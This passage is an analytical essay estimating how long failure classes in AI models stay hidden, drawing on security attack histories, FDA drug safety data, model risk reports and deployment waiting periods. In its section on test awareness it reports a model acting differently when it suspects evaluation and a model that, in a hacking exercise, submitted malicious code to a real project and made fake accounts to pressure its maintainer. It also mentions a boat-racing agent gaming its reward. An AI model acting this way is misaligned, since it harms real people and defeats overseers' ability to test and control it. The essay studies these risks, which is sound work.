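| No upper limit | 1.7 years |

We would expect the observed median of 1.5 years if failure classes in language models took as long to find as attack classes, which take 10.5 years on average. Even if failure classes took centuries to find, the expected median would be only 1.7 years. Moving the start dates for tools and teams back to 2023 raises the observed median to 1.9 years, but also raises this upper limit to 2.1.

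Fitting a corrected exponential distribution to the individual lags, as for the security classes, gives a mean of about 3.4 years, compared with 1.6 without the correction. But the nine lags are compatible with any mean from just over one year upwards.

Comparing similar periods gives some sign that attack classes are discovered faster in language models. Only three language model classes (prompt injection, extraction and the erratic tokens) have been possible for more than six years, and their median lag is 2.3 years. Seven of the 18 security classes had a first working attack within 7.8 years, with a median lag of 4.7 years. One more old language model class with a long lag would remove much of the difference.

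## Judging whether the security record applies to AI

The language model classes are too new to show how long such failures usually stay hidden, so any estimate has to rely on a figure from another field. That only makes sense if failures in the two fields are discovered in similar ways.

### What has to be alike

Four conditions largely determine how long a failure class stays hidden:

- How people adopt the feature. Wide use gives more people a chance to run into the failure, and gradual adoption gives them time to do so before much depends on it.
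- Who searches, and with what tools. Few people could study a processor closely in 2000, while anyone can question a chatbot.
- Whether the failure is visible. A crash attracts attention, but a secret left in a cache does not.
- Whether the failure needs an adversary. If it does, somebody has to look for it on purpose. If it doesn't, accidents may reveal it, as happened with Rowhammer.

The security record can apply to AI even though the fields differ, if we can correct for the differences. The corrected mean lag for attack classes was about 10.5 years. If three times as many people searched for a similar class in AI, equally well and independently of each other, the mean would fall to 3.5 years. If only one in five of their searches could expose the failure, it would then rise to 17.5 years. Nobody has measured either factor for AI, so at best we can say whether each difference lengthens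 or shortens the lag.

### The case for the comparison

AI companies add features to improve performance, as processor designers did with speculative execution. For example, developers let language models accept longer inputs so that people could submit long documents, which also made a new kind of jailbreak possible. In both fields, testing covers only the failures that somebody has already thought of.

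Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drew the comparison in two fictional dialogues. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a security professional explains to a philanthropist why secure software is difficult to build. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), the philanthropist asks about a new kind of system that may face "adverse optimization pressures", meaning that something keeps pushing it towards its weak points. The professional replies that this is serious if the builders would have to invent their own best practices instead of looking them up. A system that new has no list of known attacks, so all of its failure classes are still undiscovered.

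In *Security Mindset*, Abram quotes an example of the mindset from the security expert Bruce Schneier. A company sells a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership, and Schneier's first thought was to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police. Abram adds that, for Yudkowsky, the mindset involves more than spotting lots of flaws like this. Bernstein, for example, went further when he made DNS ports random years before anyone had a practical way to exploit predictable ones.

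Another forum post, *Security Mindset* by elspood (2022), draws lessons for AI from more than twenty years of attacking and defending software. One lesson is that "security doesn't happen by accident", because a system has only the protections its designers built in.

People remember security failures and forget successes, which weakens this case. The 18 attack classes all come from features that went wrong, and nobody has counted the equally new features that never enabled an attack. The record can show that a failure class may stay hidden for decades, but not that every new feature hides one. Even elspood wrote, in a comment under *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, that getting AI systems to act as intended (alignment) is in many ways a different problem from software security.

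### The case against it

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, objects that machine learning doesn't behave like security engineering. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model does little harm, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. Developers can train copies of a model for different tasks, add up the changes to their weights (the numbers a model learns), and get one model that does several of the tasks. Larger models are often more robust, but security rarely gets easier as a system grows.

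Pope's main argument is that attackers adapt to defeat a defence, whereas training does not adapt to defeat its designers. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks today may therefore soon stop almost none, but on Pope's argument a method that gives a model good values 99% of the time will keep working. Pope accepts that users attack deployed models, and that a model with hostile aims would be an adversary too.

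This is a strong objection to using security to judge how difficult alignment is. It is a weaker objection to using security's lags to estimate how long AI failures stay hidden, because a failure can stay hidden without an attacker. Among the nine language model classes, the erratic tokens had the longest lag, although no attacker was involved. A model's tolerance of disruption may even remove clues, because a faulty model usually keeps producing fluent text instead of crashing, which would at least show that something was wrong.

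Training can also cause failures without hostile intent, because it reinforces whatever behavior scores well. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mention a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It kept circling one area, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue against the comparison, but on the basis of how organisations adopt technology. They argue that an AI system has to perform reliably where less is at stake before anyone lets it make important decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. On this view, people would find most classes of failure while the failures still did little damage.

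The essay describes failures that got through testing. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, went wrong in long conversations because its developers had evidently not expected more than a handful of messages. Google apparently never tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Narayanan and Kapoor note that neither use was highly consequential, which fits their argument that highly consequential ones come later.

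Early use can reveal a failure only if the conditions for it are already present. For example, years of use on office computers did not reveal Spectre. A failure that requires many agents working together, or a model with real authority, will not show up in a chatbot that just answers questions.

Critics also doubt that adoption will be slow. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that speculative risks should be set aside. A later reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that progress can be predictable without being continuous. If companies give models important work within months, people will learn less from the early stages of adoption.

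Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that "there is no useful reference class" for AI risk, meaning no set of similar past events from which to calculate a probability. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) similarly criticises Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares for relying on parables and analogies. Both criticisms are aimed at predictions of catastrophe, which has no past cases to count. Researchers can count past discovery lags, and they can test the comparison with AI as the language model classes age. The choice of security over some other field still needs a defence, and one way to check it is to try another field with good data.

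### Drugs found harmful after approval

A new drug resembles a language model in some ways that a processor does not. Its harmful effects come from a complicated system that nobody designed, can occur without an adversary, and can look like ordinary illness. Drug regulators also keep a complete list of approved products, including those that never caused trouble, whereas security has no such list.

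Nicholas Downing and colleagues used this list to follow all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, they counted 123 safety events: three withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the FDA's most serious kind) and 59 safety announcements. These affected 71 of the drugs (32%). The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years, and the middle half of these times fell between 2.5 and 6.0 years. katheride's *Hot Topics*, a library's research blog, reproduces these results.

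It would be a mistake to conclude that a drug is probably safe once it has passed 4.2 years, because the median covers only drugs that had an event. Suppose that every drug had the same constant chance of a first event each year. The study's estimate that 30.8% of drugs were affected within ten years then gives:

```
yearly rate = −ln(1 − 0.308) / 10 = 0.037
median time of first events within ten years = 4.5 years
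share of those events after year six = 36%
```

The observed median is close to 4.5 years, about what we would see if the danger never declined. But only a quarter of first events came after year six, which suggests that discoveries slowed somewhat. Older data point to a long tail. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites a study in which half of all new boxed warnings took more than seven years to appear.

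Less complete testing before approval seems to leave more problems to find afterwards. Drugs that the FDA approved early on preliminary evidence had 2.2 times the rate of safety events, and drugs approved close to a regulatory deadline had 1.9 times the rate. But drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events, so a quick review does not by itself suggest that more problems remain.

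Newer figures for cancer drugs look worse, partly because they define a safety action more loosely. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 drugs approved early between 2011 and 2020 (69%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. That count includes any new warning or precaution, and only six of the drugs received a new boxed warning.

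Two differences limit what we can learn about AI from the drug figures. A safety event concerns one product, so it is closer to a failure in one model than to a failure class. The 4.2 years also run until a regulator acts, which may be well after doctors first suspect a problem, so the time to a first hint is probably shorter. Undiscovered cases also remain a problem in Downing's study. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports Downing's caution that the study cannot show whether the right number of problems is being found.

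The drug record supports a lag of several years in discovering harms that need no attacker, even in a field with formal trials and a regulator. About two thirds of new products had no recorded event in their first ten years, a share that the security sample cannot measure.

### Which way the differences move the lag

Far more people use language models than ever studied processors, and using one takes no special equipment. People therefore find failures sooner when an ordinary user can trigger and recognise them. Wide use helps much less with other failures. For example, ChatGPT was in heavy public use for months before anyone recognised that it could output copies of its training data. Outsiders also cannot examine a closed model's weights.

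AI-run search also shortens the lag, particularly where a program can confirm a failure. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and that defenders gained most because they had deeper access to the systems. When the internet made network worms possible, bug bounties, automated testing and better patching helped to contain them. They admit that the transition was painful, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites.

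These remedies mostly shortened the time to repair known kinds of flaw. Finding a new kind also requires someone to recognise it. Random testing by Miller's team exposed a format string flaw, but the team did not recognise it as a new kind.

Companies often replace their models within months, but failures that come from the models' shared design survive the change. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) says that testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they tried. The time needed to find a general jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. Jailbreaking as a class of attack had been discovered long before, and replacing the models did not restart its discovery lag.

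Failures peculiar to one model may disappear when the model is replaced, before anyone finds them. Suppose such a failure takes 3.4 years to find on average, which is the uncertain estimate for the nine language model classes. The chance of finding it is then about 25% in a model used for one year and about 14% in a model used for six months. The failures that nobody finds still do harm but leave no lag to record, so the published lags look short even though the failures were no easier to find. Rapid replacement also gives searchers less time to get to know each model, and Clark and colleagues found that such familiarity matters for ordinary software.

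Attack classes probably stay hidden longer in AI models because a model's behaviour is learned rather than designed. Horn found Spectre after reading Intel's manuals, but no manual describes what a language model will do in every situation. Elspood's rule also fails for models in two ways, since a model can acquire a protection that nobody designed and lose it for reasons nobody understands.

Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of how such a fault can stay hidden in a simpler learned system. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. The tool had learned to rely on this information, which would not be available when a prediction was needed.

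Experiments on models are quick to run, which partly offsets the lack of a manual. A researcher can give a model thousands of variations of a task in a day, while a drug trial takes years. But the researcher still has to know which variations to try and what counts as a bad result.

### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a memory chip, which flips the same bits whether or not anyone is testing it, a language model may detect signs that a situation is artificial and behave differently as a result. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

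In the worst case, such suspicion could hide a failure almost completely. Imagine that a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, but never when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 96% of test runs:

| | Model never suspects a test | Model suspects a test in 96% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of misbehaviour in one test run | 1% | 0.04% |
| Average number of runs to see it once | 100 | 2,500 |
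| Chance of seeing it at least once in 500 runs | 99% | 18% |

The same testers would need 25 times as many runs. If suspicion doesn't change what the model does, they would need no more runs than before. The 96% figure alone can't show which case applies, because a model can consider that it is in a test and still act as it otherwise would.

An incident in July 2026 shows that suspicion can also make behaviour worse. AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports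 that no harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked when, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in models from other companies, and recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is fake.

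Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models may have been better trained or more aware of being tested. A repaired failure and a concealed one can look the same in a test, so the discovery lag may seem to have ended in a repair when the failure is still there.

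Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Defenders can inspect a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add safeguards outside the model. Processor researchers in the 1990s lacked these advantages, but some may be getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI's researchers expected.

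Test awareness therefore delays the discovery of any failure that a model shows less often when it detects signs of a test. People may still notice the failure in ordinary use, but only after the model is released.

### A judgement for each type of failure

The lags in this table are judgements based on both records and the differences above, and apply to the first public demonstration.

| Type of failure | Best comparison | Likely lag |
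|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the software around a model, such as leaks from encrypted replies | Security, closely | Up to about eight years, and less where old warnings apply |
| Attacks through a model's input, such as prompt injection | Security, with many more searchers | A few years |
| Obvious failures in ordinary use, such as Bing's long conversations | Neither | Weeks or months |
| Harm that looks like a normal result, such as missed sepsis cases | Drugs | Two to six years if someone records outcomes, longer if not |
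| Failures that a model shows less often when it suspects a test | Neither | No upper limit from either record |

For attacks through a model's input, the security record is a better guide to how long they take to fix than to how long they take to discover. SQL injection persisted for many years after its fix was published, and prompt injection has no fix as reliable.

The comparison with drugs depends on whether someone checks the AI's output against outcomes. A hospital that keeps a tool's predictions can discover that the tool misses sepsis by checking which patients developed it. If a company uses agents to write reports and nobody checks the reports against events, even a common failure could go unnoticed for years.

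For failures that depend on whether a model suspects it is being tested, the most useful evidence would be a comparison of its behaviour in tests and in real use on similar tasks. If the two match over many cases, test results are more informative and the drug record becomes a reasonable guide. If they don't, a longer period of clean tests is little reason to think the failure is absent.

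## Estimating how much is still unknown at a given point in an AI deployment

A company that has used an AI system for a year without meeting a new kind of failure may want to know how many kinds it has yet to meet. If a hidden failure class has the same chance of discovery every year, a short formula gives the share that people know about so far:

```
share known after t years = 1 − 2^(−t/m)
```

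The median lag is m years, so people find half of the classes in the first m years. Because the chance of discovery stays the same, they find half of the rest in the next m years, which leaves a quarter still hidden.

The lags of the nine language model classes suggest a median of about two years after correction for truncation. The lags of the 18 security classes suggest a median of 7.3 years but are also compatible with a median of 15 years, which is a reasonable pessimistic scenario.

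| Time since the classes became possible | Median lag of 2 years | Median lag of 7.3 years | Median lag of 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16% | 5% | 2% |
| 1 year | 29% | 9% | 5% |
| 2 years | 50% | 17% | 9% |
| 5 years | 82% | 38% | 21% |
| 10 years | 97% | 61% | 37% |

Suppose a system has 20 failure classes on the day it goes into use. After a year, people would know about six of them if the median time to discovery is two years, but only one if it is 15 years. Finding 18 would take between six and seven years in the first case and about 50 in the second.

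### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses elapsed time, but people find failures by searching, so they learn nothing about a system in a year when nobody examines it. Suppose people start searching at a rate that would give a median discovery time of 15 years, and double their effort every year. In five years they would do as much searching as in 45 years at the original rate, and would find 87% of the attack classes instead of 21%. The difference in the first year would be small, with 6% found instead of 5%.

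Only searches that could reveal an unknown class count as search effort. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) distinguishes between fixed tests, which measure known risks, monitoring of a model during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

The release date of a model is usually the wrong date to count from, because a new model inherits most of its features from older ones. An AI assistant released in December 2026 might combine four features that appeared at different times:

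| Feature | In use since | Share known, median of 2 years | Share known, median of 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and outside text share one input | June 2020 | 89% | 26% |
| Very long inputs | May 2023 | 71% | 15% |
| Tool descriptions from outside suppliers | November 2024 | 52% | 9% |
| Teams of agents | August 2025 | 36% | 6% |

It isn't always clear how much experience with an older system applies to a newer one. Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals partly because it resembled Claude Opus 4.5. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, disagreed in part. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says the changes in scale and training may have been too large for the older model's behaviour to offer much assurance. Rowhammer is a precedent, since it appeared when manufacturers made an old design denser without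 adding any feature.

The lag before a failure class is found starts when the feature that makes it possible is added, so a system that keeps changing never becomes fully known. If new features bring in one failure class a year, the number of hidden classes eventually levels off at the mean lag in years. That is about three classes if the median lag is two years, and about 22 if the median is 15.

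The formula also gives only the share of attack classes found so far, and the number still hidden depends on the median time to discovery. Suppose that one year after a system's features came into use, people have found six classes. If the median is two years, those six are 29% of the total, and about 14 more are hidden. If the median is 15 years, they are less than 5%, and about 127 are hidden. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't provide the number either, because it gives the chance that the next find will be a new class, not how many classes remain.

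Comparing two independent searches can help estimate how many kinds of failure are still unknown. Suppose one team finds 12 kinds and another finds 10, including 6 that the first team also found. The first team therefore caught 60% of what the second team found. If it caught the same share of all kinds, there are 20 in total, and both teams missed 4 of them. This estimate is too low if the teams use similar tools or if some kinds are hard for anyone to find. METR reasoned similarly about Opus 4.6 when it pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had missed and suspected that there was more.

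### Waiting periods and what they are for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, which he runs, would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could lengthen. Amodei proposed that legislation set an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

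These waits are meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if Anthropic kept to it while AI was speeding up its own development. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, which models how fast AI could improve, supports the idea but would make the wait longer.

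Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its alignment methods. This delay isn't comparable to a discovery lag, because nobody can discover failures in a model that doesn't exist yet.

Testing before release is closer to a search for failures, but its length varies widely. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months to test GPT-4, but that OpenAI had recently given some testers only days. The table shows how many of the failure classes introduced by a new feature would be found in each period if people searched only as hard as they have in the past.

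| Period | Purpose | Median of 2 years | Median of 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week of testing | Check a model before release | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 14 days (Anthropic) | Slow self-improvement | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposal) | Slow self-improvement | 5 to 8% | about 1% |
| Six months of testing (GPT-4) | Check a model before release | 16% | 2% |

The 14-day wait has found little, but it would be unfair to criticise it for that because Anthropic did not introduce it to find failures. A model may still have unknown failures when the wait ends. The wait gives testers a little time before a new model starts to influence its successors, which matters because one model can pass traits to a related one through data that looks harmless.

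Testers can search much harder than the public does. To find half of the new classes in 14 days, they would need 52 times the usual effort if the median time to discovery is two years, and about 390 times if it is 15 years. AI tools might make a 52-fold increase achievable for failures that a program can confirm, but more effort may not help without new tests. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before Anthropic released the model. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and said that doing so would take more hard tasks.

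### Whether current methods would notice a higher risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment (unintended aims) affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One reason it gives is the company's experience with earlier models. The report says this conclusion could be wrong if a model's behaviour changes suddenly with scale, if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or if misalignment that appears only in certain situations is harder to find than expected.

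Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's opinion of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

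That last doubt matters most for estimating what is unknown. If a method would report a low risk whether the true risk was low or high, we learn very little from its result. If the models are safe mainly because they are not very capable, that reason weakens as models become more capable, even if nobody finds a new failure.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up its own development. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

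Known dangers can go unmonitored for a long time. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers that automatically screen for misuse. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

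When tests are weak, evaluators may give weight to a model's record in public use. METR's review of Opus 4.6 said that its conclusion would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. How much such a record is worth depends on how quickly the failure would show itself. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain serious failure, and four weeks pass without any sign of it:

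| Median time for such a failure to come to light | Chance that the model has it after four clean weeks |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2.7% |
| 2 years | 9.8% |
| 15 years | almost exactly 10% |

METR's reasoning is sound for failures that would quickly cause an obvious incident. A few quiet weeks say almost nothing about the slower ones.

### Learning from use, or doing harm first

OpenAI has long argued for iterative deployment, which means releasing systems step by step and learning from how people use them. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company said that no amount of testing would let it predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. On this view, keeping a model in the laboratory until it seems safe only delays the discovery of its failures, and the company then faces them all at once with a more powerful model.

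David Collingridge described the opposing worry in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. SQL injection followed this pattern. In 1994 there were few websites, and they could easily have changed how they built queries, but nobody had yet described the attack.

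Releasing a system gradually helps less to discover failures than it may seem. If a failure happens once in 100,000 uses, and the people affected recognise and report it one time in ten, it will happen ten times on average before someone reports it, however fast use grows. Reaching that point takes almost three years at a thousand uses a day and one day at a million.

The slower release also means fewer failures during the repair. If the repair takes 30 days, the failure happens about 300 more times in the system with a million daily uses, and probably not at all in the one with a thousand. The three years also give researchers time to find the failure before it has happened ten times. Researchers found most of the nine language model attack classes by experimenting, so giving many outside researchers early access could teach OpenAI much of what it hopes to learn from the public, while exposing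 fewer people.

I think OpenAI's argument is strong for failures that users notice and a company can reverse, such as Bing's strange replies in long conversations. It is weak where nobody checks the results, because wider use then adds harm but little knowledge. It fails for irreversible harm, because even one occurrence is too many.

People who want AI development to slow down also disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and thinks very low risk requires many years of slower development, because nobody is close to knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. Discovery lags can't settle this dispute, but with a median lag of 15 years, a five-year slowdown would leave about four in five of today's new failure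 classes hidden.

### What a deployer can do under either scenario

A company or public body that uses an AI system can't know which median is right. It can still take four precautions that are worthwhile in both cases, because they don't depend on knowing what the next failure will be:

1. Keep an inventory of features, with the date each came into wide use. When a supplier offers an update, look for features that are new or that the system now combines for the first time. A hospital whose assistant could only summarise notes should treat the ability to order tests as a new start date, even if the underlying model is the same.
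2. Set limits that can be lifted later. The hospital could let the assistant draft orders for a doctor to approve, and allow it to place routine ones itself after a year of checked results. Raising a limit is easy, whereas taking away a function that staff rely on is hard, which is Collingridge's problem on a small scale.
3. Test the way to withdraw the system. Switch it off for a day and see whether people can still do the work. This also shows which other programs have come to depend on it.
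4. Retest after each new class. When someone publishes a new kind of failure, check every system that has the enabling feature, including those that passed all earlier tests. Keep records of what the systems did, so that staff can also search for cases that have already happened. This avoids adding a long response delay, like those for TCP and DNS, to the discovery lag.

The right balance between these precautions depends on the median time a failure class stays hidden. If the median is about two years, about four in five of a feature's failure classes are known after five years of careful use, and a deployer can reasonably lift many of the limits on it. If the median is 15 years, most of the classes are still hidden at that point, and the limits on anything irreversible should stay.
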